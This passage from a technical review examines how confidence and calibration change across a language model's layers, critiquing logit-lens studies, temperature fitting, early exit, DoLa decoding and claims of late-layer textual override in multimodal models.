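Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the correction depends on the directions that entropy neurons write to, which the unembedding maps to almost zero. They rebuilt Phi-2's unembedding without the smallest 5, 10 or 15 per cent of its singular values. Accuracy hardly changed. ECE fluctuated slightly and MCE somewhat more, and calibration in the middle layers sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. They conclude that these directions play only a secondary role in the correction.

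However, truncating the unembedding leaves the main effect of entropy neurons intact. These neurons act through the final norm, which comes before the unembedding, so a truncated unembedding receives the same normalised vector. Removing their effect would require deleting the truncated directions from the residual vector before the norm, or holding the norm's divisor fixed as Stolfo and colleagues did. The small changes in ECE therefore don't rule out a large role for entropy neurons.

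### Does the lens create the peak?

The reading at layer 31 is the model's actual output, so its ECE is exact. The reading at layer 28 is what the model would output if its last three layers were removed. High ECE at layer 28 shows that this truncated model would be overconfident, but it doesn't show that the full model is overconfident at that point and that later layers detect this.

Suppose a question has two options, and the logit lens at layer 28 puts the leading one 2 logits ahead, which gives it a probability of 88 per cent. The last three layers then add a component that the unembedding maps to zero, doubling the length of the vector. The final normalization therefore halves the lead to 1 logit, and the probability falls to 73 per cent. If such answers are right 73 per cent of the time, the output is perfectly calibrated and the reading at layer 28 is 15 points too high. The late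 layers could shrink the lead by the same factor on every question, without any information about which answers are doubtful.

Repeating the measurement with the tuned lens would probably remove the peak. On text like its training text, an ideal tuned lens is on average no more confident than the model's output, because its readings are averages of final distributions. We would therefore learn little about what causes the peak from its absence. The lens's remaining KL divergence from the output would be more useful. If it were close to zero at layer 28, the later adjustment would be almost fully predictable from the vector at that layer. A large divergence could come from new information or from processing that an affine map can't copy.

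One could repeat the measurement with matched temperatures, dividing each layer's logits by a single number chosen to make that layer's average confidence equal the output's. This can't change a layer's answers. If the peak disappeared, a change of scale would be enough to explain it. If it remained, the last layers must have lowered confidence more on some questions than on others, as a real correction would.

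Nobody seems to have published either repeat for ordinary transformers. The closest match, *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026), studies recursive models, which run the same layers several times. It stopped the models at various depths and fitted the temperature that best calibrated their predictions. In models trained at a fixed depth, this temperature was between 1.38 and 1.63 at every shallower depth, which means those predictions were too confident. At full depth it was about 1.00, so the predictions needed no correction. In models trained with varying depths, it stayed near 1 throughout.

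This is good evidence that reading a model at a depth where it was never trained to produce output can make it look overconfident. *SpecBound* (2026) addresses the same problem in faster inference, where a model stops early once a layer is confident enough. It raises the temperature in shallow layers to prevent spuriously confident exits. But the recursive models were overconfident by a similar amount at every depth except the full one. In Joshi and colleagues' models, ECE rises and then falls over several layers, so a uniform mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

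*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) uses the tuned lens to measure when answers settle, not how well calibrated they are. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later than right ones. This correlation was positive in 97 per cent of model-dataset combinations and below 0.3 in 80 per cent, so the depth at which an answer settles is a weak indication of whether it is right.

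### Comparing the designs

Other studies have measured calibration by layer with different methods. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) trained probes to predict how far the model's probability for each option was from the truth. They then used these predictions to correct the model's output.

| Study | Reading method | Answer scored | ECE near the end |
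|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Logit lens | The layer's own | Rises, then falls |
| *A Layer-wise Study* | Logit lens | The layer's own | Rises, then falls |
| Zhou and colleagues | Unembedding, with no final norm in the formula | The model's final answer | Falls for English, rises for most other languages |
| Miao and colleagues | Trained probe that corrects the output | The corrected answer | Rises slightly |

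Miao and colleagues' curve for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model gives the ECE of the corrected output for each choice of probe layer, not the calibration of the layers themselves. ECE was lowest with probes on layers 19 to 24, which shows where their probes could best extract information about correctness.

Joshi and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues obtained different curves for similar models on similar questions. Joshi and colleagues found that ECE on English MMLU questions rises and then falls in the late layers of Llama 3 8B. Zhou and colleagues found that ECE on English questions falls steadily until the last layer in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Scoring the final answer instead of the layer's own can't easily explain the difference, because the two answers should mostly match once accuracy has settled. The missing norm is a more likely cause. Without it, confidence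 tends to rise with depth, so earlier readings may be too flat to be overconfident. The models also differ in their training, and Zhou and colleagues put eight worked examples in each prompt.

### Restyled news

*A Layer-wise Study* mostly follows Joshi and colleagues' method, so its agreement with them shows that the pattern extends to another task, but doesn't test the lens. It covers three instruction-tuned models and three datasets. In all nine combinations, ECE rises in the upper layers and falls at the end. The output's calibration depends on the dataset. Llama 3 8B judges 87 per cent of the articles in LUN correctly, with an ECE of 0.016. On GossipCop, which is harder, it is right 60 per cent of the time, with an ECE of 0.173. If the final fall in ECE is a correction, it is far from complete on GossipCop.

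The study then tested the models on articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, giving fake stories the style of respectable newspapers and real stories the style of tabloids. Accuracy fell to 56–69 per cent of its original level, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. In a separate test, sensational or emotional rewrites raised ECE by 0.22 to 0.40, while sober ones changed it by −0.03 to +0.10. The study infers that the rewriting suppresses the correction phase.

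The paper's own numbers suggest that the late layers still lower confidence on restyled LUN articles, but by too little. It gives Llama 3's confidence in the upper layers as about 95 per cent on these articles. At the output, average accuracy is 49 per cent and average ECE is 0.335. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence at the output is at most 82 per cent, compared with 85 to 89 per cent on the original articles. If these figures are right, the last layers lowered confidence by at least 13 points on the restyled articles, and confidence at the output was slightly lower than on the originals, but accuracy was 38 points lower.

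If the reduction depended on how reliable each answer was, it should have grown much more. The result fits better with late layers applying a similar reduction whether or not the model is right, which happens to give good calibration on ordinary LUN articles. The evidence is limited because the rewritten articles may be unusual enough to disrupt the models on any task. The study's proposed check is to have the models sort the same rewrites by topic.

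### When an earlier layer looks better calibrated

Zhou and colleagues tested eight families of models on translated MMLU questions in 15 languages and on a reading test in 122 language variants. For English, the last layer gave the best calibrated confidence. For most other languages, an earlier layer did better, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA 3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a multilingual model. At layer 29 of LLaMA 3, ECE was lower than at the output by more than 13 points for German and more than 16 for Hindi. The same pattern appeared in a model with 70 billion parameters. They suggest that the last layers specialise in English output, which makes confidence less well calibrated in other languages.

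Their scoring alone can produce such a result. They use the accuracy of the final answer for every layer. If confidence rises with depth from near zero to well above this accuracy, it must be close to the accuracy at some layer in between. ECE can then be low there even if the layer is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The lower the accuracy, the earlier this should happen.

Zhou and colleagues' results on mathematics problems fit this prediction. They measured LLaMA 3's confidence as the average gap in probability between the top two tokens as it wrote its answer:

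| Language | Accuracy (%) | Layer with the lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 18 | 23 |
| French | 41 | 27 |
| Thai | 41 | 27 |
| Japanese | 45 | 28 |
| Russian | 53 | 30 |
| German | 55 | 29 |
| Spanish | 55 | 29 |
| English | 64 | 29 |

The best-calibrated layer comes earliest for Bengali, where the model is usually wrong, and latest for the languages in which it does well. An English bias in the last layers isn't needed to explain this order.

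#### Problems with the multiple-choice figures

Some of the ECE values for the translated MMLU questions are higher than the standard formula allows. The error on a single question is one minus the confidence if the answer is right, and the confidence itself if it is wrong. Grouping questions into bins cannot raise the average error, so ECE cannot exceed that average. In Chinese, LLaMA 3 was right 23.1 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 22.2 per cent on right answers and 23.6 per cent on wrong ones. Its ECE can therefore be at most 36 per cent, but the reported value is 41.9 per cent.

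Zhou and colleagues may have averaged the bins without weighting them by size, in which case a bin with three questions would count as much as one with 300. Mistral's accuracy in Bengali was 0.1 per cent and its reported ECE was 49.7 per cent. Ten equally weighted bins, centred on confidences from 5 to 95 per cent, would give about that ECE if almost every answer was wrong.

The same data also suggest that the confidence scores cover more than the four answer letters. The highest of four probabilities that add up to one can't be below 25 per cent, yet LLaMA 3's average confidence was 23.2 per cent in Chinese and 24.0 per cent in Japanese. Some of the underconfidence outside English may therefore come from probability assigned to other tokens. Mistral's accuracy of 0.1 per cent on four-option questions in Bengali suggests that its top token there was rarely an answer letter.

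The Brier score avoids the problem with bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Zhou and colleagues report it for the last layer and for the earlier layer that did best on separate validation questions, with and without temperature scaling:

| Brier score (%) | LLaMA 3 | Aya |
|---|---|---|
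| Last layer | 23.0 | 30.5 |
| Last layer, rescaled | 22.6 | 23.8 |
| Best earlier layer | 22.8 | 27.1 |
| Best earlier layer, rescaled | 20.6 | 22.5 |

For Aya, applying a single temperature to the last layer helps twice as much as switching to an earlier layer, so its main problem is overconfidence. For LLaMA 3, neither change helps much alone, but the two together do. Its earlier layer seems to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better but to put its confidence on the wrong scale. Switching to the earlier layer raised the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one from 64 to 71 per cent in LLaMA 3, but lowered it from 68 to 67 per cent in Aya. The evidence that an earlier layer gives better confidence outside English is therefore good for LLaMA 3 but weaker for Aya.

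### Why sharpening can help or harm

Whether sharpening improves calibration depends on how confident the earlier reading was and how often the answer is right. In the example with "cold", the late layers double every logit and raise the top probability from 50 to 73 per cent. If such answers are right 75 per cent of the time, the calibration error falls from 25 points to 2. If they are right half the time, it rises from 0 to 23 points. A late stage that flattens predictions has the opposite effects.

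In the multilingual study, LLaMA 3 is underconfident at its output and Aya is overconfident. Outside English, LLaMA 3's average confidence is 34.5 per cent and its accuracy is 41.2 per cent, so some additional sharpening would improve its calibration on average. Aya's average confidence is about 77 per cent and its accuracy about 49 per cent, so the same sharpening would worsen its calibration. Training after pretraining may contribute to such differences. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work in which common methods of training on human preferences worsened calibration.

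LLaMA 3's confidence is close to its accuracy in English (59 against 61 per cent) but well below it in German (34 against 44 per cent). A late update that sharpened both by the same factor could correct the underconfidence in German but make the English predictions overconfident.

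## Separating a change of confidence from a change of answer

Four checks, done in sequence, can distinguish a change of confidence from a change of answer: comparing token ranks, fitting a temperature, repeating the reading with another lens, and intervening on the late components. Calibration curves can't make this distinction. The rank comparison and the temperature fit need only saved logits, but only the intervention tests what causes the change.

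### Comparing ranks

Rescaling the logits can't reorder the tokens, so it preserves accuracy, which *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) calls a defining characteristic of temperature scaling. If a layer and the output have different top tokens, something other than scale must have changed. When the final LayerNorm has a learned shift, this inference requires first subtracting each token's fixed offset from both sets of logits.

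As well as checking whether the layer's top token matches the output's, it helps to record the rank of each token in the other distribution. Some common measures depend on both rank and scale. Liu and colleagues, for example, also check whether the generated token belongs to the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90 per cent of a layer's probability. Flattening the distribution enlarges that set, so a token can enter it without changing rank.

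Researchers have long used rank comparison, from nostalgebraist's first plots to the prediction depth of Belrose and colleagues. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to factual questions that models answer with high confidence. They found the layer from which the final top token stays on top in the logit lens. In the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, this layer averaged 28.4 for wrong answers and 27.3 for right ones. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, it averaged 35.3 for both. This means that in at least about 30% of cases, the final token took its lasting lead only in the last layer.

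That is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that late layers only adjust an existing answer, because the earlier leads were small. In Mistral, the top token led the runner-up by at most about 0.3 logits through layer 26, which made it at most about 1.35 times as likely. A small change can reverse such a lead. The lead's later growth is also less surprising because Huang and colleagues selected answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95 per cent. A token with that probability must lead by at least 2.9 logits. The selection therefore guaranteed a large lead at the output, but it didn't determine the depth at which that lead appeared.

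### Fitting a temperature

The next check asks how much of the gap a change of scale can explain. Divide all of a layer's logits $z_\ell$ by one number, and choose the number that brings the readings closest to the model's final distributions $p$ over many positions:

$$T_\ell = \arg\min_{T>0}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_\ell/T)\big)\Big].$$

A temperature above 1 means the reading was too sharp, and one below 1 means it was too flat. The KL divergence that remains after the fit is the part a single change of scale can't explain. As with any fitted number, one should choose the temperature on one set of text and measure the remaining divergence on another.

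Suppose the lens gives tokens A, B and C logits of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the fit for three possible outputs.

| Output logits | Top token | KL before, in bits | Best temperature | KL after, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | A | 0.10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, −1, 0 | A | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 0.5, 1, 0 | B | 0.38 | 5.5 | 0.10 |

If the output is (1, 0.5, 0), a temperature of 2 reproduces it exactly, so the late layers have changed only the scale. If the output is (0.5, 1, 0), the model has changed its answer to B, but fitting a temperature still removes about three-quarters of the divergence. More divergence remains when the output is (2, −1, 0), because the late layers have suppressed B, even though A is still on top. The remaining divergence can therefore be small even when the answer has changed.

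The fit does well on the changed answer by making the reading's probabilities nearly equal. At a temperature of 5.5, A, B and C have probabilities of 40, 33 and 27 per cent. Equal probabilities would leave 0.11 bits, hardly more than the 0.10 that the fit leaves. For the output (2, −1, 0), equal probabilities would leave 0.83 bits, so the fit's 0.18 is a much better result. The equal-probability baseline is worth reporting, and is $\log_2 V$ minus the entropy of the output for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Over a full vocabulary, a temperature as high as 5.5 would usually spread the probability over thousands of irrelevant tokens, so the fit would seldom give one that high. This kind of flattening is more likely in studies that rescale the probabilities of a few answer letters.

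Fitting a separate temperature at each position never leaves more divergence than fitting a single shared temperature, at least on the positions used for the fit. If it leaves far less, the late layers probably change the scale by different amounts in different contexts, as entropy neurons would. But separate temperatures can also fit a changed answer more closely, which makes the rank comparison more important.

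Matching a lens reading to the model's own output follows directly from splitting the gap into a scale term and a direct term, but it doesn't seem to be an established method. Two papers describe similar methods. *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling* (2022) fits one temperature per intermediate layer, but for linear probes that it combines into a single classifier. *Beyond Depth Truncation* fits a temperature at each depth to calibrate predictions.

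### Using another lens, then intervening

A change of top token in the logit lens may come from the format of the layer's vector, so the next check is to repeat both measurements with the tuned lens. An ideal tuned lens already minimises the divergence from the model's output, so its best temperature is exactly 1. A fitted temperature far from 1 therefore suggests that the lens needs more training, or that the text under study differs from the text the lens was trained on.

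If the tuned lens matches the output and the logit lens doesn't, the late layers may still have produced the answer, since the tuned lens can predict it before those layers compute it. Researchers including Gupta and colleagues already compare lenses this way, but adding the temperature fit extends the method.

Neither lens shows what information the model uses, and Fedzechkina and colleagues make the same point about probes. To test the late components, one can replace their outputs with averages and repeat the rank comparison and the temperature fit on the altered model. If the fitted temperature moves towards 1 and the ranks stay the same, the components were rescaling the prediction. If the layer's top token returns to the top of the output, the components helped to change the answer. The frozen-norm test of Stolfo and colleagues then shows how much of the effect passes through the final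 norm. Such replacements are standard, but this interpretation of the results follows from the definitions and needs testing.

### Early exit

Early exit saves computation by letting a model stop at an intermediate layer once its confidence passes a threshold. A threshold chosen from the model's final outputs can make it stop too early or too late, because the same confidence may correspond to a different accuracy at an earlier layer.

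Suppose the model stops as soon as its top answer reaches 60 per cent. If an earlier layer reads (2, 1, 0) and the final output would be (1, 0.5, 0), the model stops at the earlier layer with A at 67 per cent, although the full model would give A only 51 per cent. If the late layers sharpen instead, as in the example where "cold" goes from 50 to 73 per cent, the model runs every layer even though the answer was already in place. Dividing each layer's logits by its fitted temperature would correct both errors. The correction matters most in the layers where an early exit would be most useful, such as those in the confidence correction phase that Joshi and colleagues describe, where accuracy has settled but the readings are still overconfident.

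A temperature can't correct a reading that ranks the wrong token first. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) examined the 24-layer model BERT-large on a task with two labels. At layer 4, the wrong label had a probability above 70 per cent in about 12 per cent of examples. Any positive temperature would leave that label above 50 per cent.

Exits can be overconfident even without a lens. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) studied image models with a separate trained classifier at each layer. In one example, a confidence threshold of 75 per cent stopped the model at layer 5 with a wrong label. The paper instead uses a reliability diagram to convert the exit layer's confidence into its observed accuracy. When correct answers are available, this is a better basis for a threshold than temperature matching, which only reproduces the full model's confidence, including its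 errors.

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that the earlier layers of language models were often overconfident in wrong answers, and that text produced from very early layers was extremely poor. No confidence threshold preserved performance when the models could exit at any layer, so the study allowed exits only at layer 16 or later, out of 32. It describes this cut-off as an empirical choice for its own tasks.

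Errors also accumulate, because each generated token becomes part of the context for the next one. If an early layer picks the same token as the full model 95 per cent of the time, independently at each position, the two texts have a less than even chance of still matching after 14 tokens.

In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), a 24-layer model produced every token from layer 12, without any confidence threshold. The text had a perplexity of 178, compared with 1.70 for the full model (lower is better), and typically stayed coherent for about eight tokens. With a threshold, a 7-billion-parameter model did much better on extraction tasks with a fixed template, where the text is easier to predict. But lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.7 raised the perplexity from 4.23 to 17.34. The paper concludes that the model needs to return to the full network when the early layer isn't confident enough,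 which limits the computation saved.

### Decoding by contrasting layers

*DoLa* (2023) proposed making models more factual by comparing the output with an earlier layer's prediction and favouring tokens that gained probability between the two. The idea is that factual knowledge emerges gradually with depth, so a gain in the later layers is a sign of a factual answer.

For each new token, DoLa chooses the candidate layer $P$ whose distribution differs most from the output. It then scores each token $v$ by

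$$F_v = \log \frac{q_L(v)}{q_P(v)},$$

where $q_L$ is the output and $q_P$ is the earlier reading, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. It first excludes tokens whose probability in the output is too small compared with the top token's. With the usual setting of 0.1, a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

We can work out what this does when the late layers change only the scale. If the output's logits are the earlier logits divided by a temperature $T$, then

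$$F_v = \Big(\frac{1}{T} - 1\Big)\, z_{P,v} + \text{constant}.$$

DoLa's scores keep the tokens in the same order if the late layers sharpened the prediction ($T$ below 1), but reverse the order if they flattened it ($T$ above 1). For example, if the logits for tokens A, B and C are (2, 1, 0) in the reading and (1, 0.5, 0) in the output, the scores are (−1, −0.5, 0) plus a constant. DoLa then gives C a probability of 51 per cent, although C is the least likely token in both distributions. The exclusion rule doesn't remove C, because its probability in the output is 19 per cent and the threshold is only about 5 per cent.

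So one should divide the earlier-layer logits by their fitted temperature before treating a contrast as evidence about facts. In this example, doing so would leave no contrast. A decoding rule based on the remaining contrast would therefore need to add it to the output's own logits, because a contrast of zero gives no basis for choosing a token.

Reversal is mainly a risk when the earlier layer is close to the end, since readings from much earlier layers are usually flatter than the output. If the earlier reading gives two tokens the same probability, the contrast leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. This may be why DoLa often has little effect. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) plotted several models and found that correct and incorrect answers on TruthfulQA both have low probability until the same layer, then rise together. Contrasting the output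 with an earlier layer therefore gives little information about which answer is correct.

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. They also corrected the scoring. The original evaluation had added up the scores $F$ over an answer's tokens as though they were log-probabilities, which can favour or penalise longer answers, and had left out the softmax. Even with the best settings for each model, the corrected results were mixed:

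| Model | TruthfulQA, one correct option | TruthfulQA, share of score on correct options | FACTOR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1 and Pythia improved clearly on TruthfulQA, and Pythia lost accuracy on FACTOR, where the model has to pick the correct continuation of a news text. Under the original scoring, Llama 1's share of the score on correct options was 0.64 instead of 0.52.

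Huang and colleagues tried DoLa on confident factual errors, using the layer two before the last as the contrast layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, DoLa removed 3.4 per cent of the errors, but ordinary decoding also removed 3.2 per cent. In Qwen3-8B, DoLa removed 5.7 per cent of the errors, but only 80.5 per cent of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

In a related experiment, they subtracted a fraction of an earlier layer's logits from the output logits, in a "raw" and a "normalized" form. With Qwen's second-to-last layer and a fraction of one-fifth, the normalized form kept every correct answer, but the raw form kept only 1 per cent. A difference in scale would explain this. If the earlier logits ranked the tokens in the same order as the output logits but were more than five times as large, subtracting a fifth of them would reverse the ranking.

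These results make scale a plausible cause of some failures, but they don't measure how much it contributes. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the method by using attention to choose the earlier layer. A better choice of layer may help, but the contrast would still include any difference in scale between the two layers.

### Did the model have the right answer and override it?

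Some studies claim that a model reaches the right answer in its middle layers and then switches to a wrong one. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, claim this about models that take both images and text. If a picture shows a red car and the text describes it as blue, such models often answer "blue". Li and colleagues argue that the late layers replace an answer based on the image with one based on the text, which they call late-layer textual override.

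They built a set of 5,969 questions about images. For each, GPT-4o wrote an accurate description and a nearly identical one with a single false statement, and two researchers checked every sample. The layer analysis used only the questions that a model answered correctly in all five trials with the accurate description. This left between 1,212 and 5,252 questions, depending on the model, and made it less likely that a failure came from not recognising what was in the image.

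At each layer, they computed a score: the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the image's answer to that of the text's answer. A positive score means the image's answer is more probable. They found the layer where the distribution changes most abruptly and compared the average score before and after it. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the score moved towards the text in 85 per cent of the cases where the model followed the false statement. It moved towards the image in 89 per cent of the cases where the model resisted the false statement and 91 per cent of the cases with an accurate description.

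Those percentages include every shift, whether or not the answer changes. A case that goes from +1 to −1 is an override, but one that goes from −0.5 to −1 also counts as a shift towards the text, even though the text's answer led throughout. Sharpening alone could therefore produce the pattern. If every score doubled, all the failures would move towards the text and all the successes towards the image, without any change of answer.

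The average trajectories are better evidence, since rescaling can't change the sign of a score. In the failures, the average was positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. But we can't tell from an average how many cases changed sign. If three cases in ten score +4 and seven score −1, the average is +0.5, even though the text's answer already leads in most cases. Li and colleagues don't report the share of failures in which the leading answer changed.

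One of their examples does pass the rank check. A picture shows a yellow banana, and the text says it is brown. "Yellow" ranks first by layers 19 to 21 of LLaVA-1.6. "Brown" then takes first place and "yellow" falls to about tenth, which a change of scale could not cause.

Even so, the reading may not reflect the image. Bananas are usually yellow, so a model might favour "yellow" without using the image. The question design could have a similar effect. According to the instructions given to GPT-4o, when a question asks whether an object is present, the answer that matches the image is always "no" and the answer that matches the text is always "yes". A general tilt towards "no" in the middle layers would then look like a preference for the image. Such a tilt is worth ruling out because the scores were already positive in the early layers, where logit-lens readings are least reliable.

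The obvious control is to remove the image and see whether the preference remains. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) uses this kind of test to study spatial reasoning, along with causal interventions on the layers. The control matters because visual information irrelevant to the answer is also easy to find. Fedzechkina and colleagues could read nearly every attribute of a scene from the residual stream, whether or not the question asked about it. Finding "yellow" in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the model was about to answer "yellow".

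It is also unclear whether Li and colleagues' code applies the final norm, which their lens formula leaves out. If it doesn't, scores will tend to grow with depth, and the missing learned gains can change which of two tokens scores higher.

Their controls include the accurate descriptions, the selection of questions the model can answer, and the comparison of failures with successes. They don't report a second lens, a temperature match, a test without the image, or an intervention on late components.

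They do intervene on the output. Their decoding method, CALRD, looks for a token that had a high probability at the layer of abrupt change and lost most of it by the end. It then mixes that layer's logits into the output's, with the weight

$$\lambda = c\,(1-\rho),$$

where $c$ is the token's earlier probability and $\rho$ is the share of it that survives, capped at 1. If a token falls from 80 per cent to 10, $\rho$ is 0.125 and the earlier logits get a weight of 0.7.

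CALRD raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on the full set of conflicting descriptions from 42.4 to 49.5 per cent. Always using the layer at 75 per cent of depth gave 45.9 per cent. DoLa raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy to 44.6 per cent but lowered InstructBLIP's from 39.6 to 32.7. CALRD's gains suggest that the earlier readings contain useful information. They are weaker evidence about override, because the text's answer is always wrong in this set, so any method that weakens it will tend to help. That explanation fits less well with CALRD's improvement on POPE, a benchmark without conflicting text.

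The net gain of 7.2 points equals about one-eighth of LLaVA-1.6's original errors. Override probably happens in some cases, such as the banana, but the study doesn't show that it causes most failures. A stronger test would be to find the late components that lower the score of the answer the image supports, replace their outputs with averages, and check whether the right answer returns only when the image is present.

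### What to report

Many of the disputes over these studies come down to details that take a sentence each to state. A report of confidence by layer should include:

- The lens, with the text and the exact model used to fit it if it needs fitting.
- How the lens handles the final norm: whether it divides by the layer's own size or the final vector's, and whether it applies the learned gains and shift. Huang and colleagues include the norm in the lens formula in their main text and omit it in an appendix, which makes their logit margins hard to interpret.
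- The layers included, whether numbering starts at zero or one, and whether the last point is the model's actual output.
- The reference for calibration, which may be the correct answer or the model's final distribution, and the tokens over which confidence is computed.
- The share of cases in which the layer and the output have the same top token, preferably with the fitted temperature and the KL divergence before and after the fit.

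For example, such a report might give these results for layer 28 of an invented 32-layer model. The logit lens, with the full final norm recomputed at that layer, has the same top token as the output on 91 per cent of held-out questions. Applying a temperature of 1.6 to the lens reduces the KL divergence between it and the output from 0.40 to 0.08 bits. The lens's average confidence is 15 points above its accuracy, compared with 3 points for the output. Rescaling would therefore account for most of the divergence, and the other 9 per cent of questions would be the ones to examine for a change of answer.
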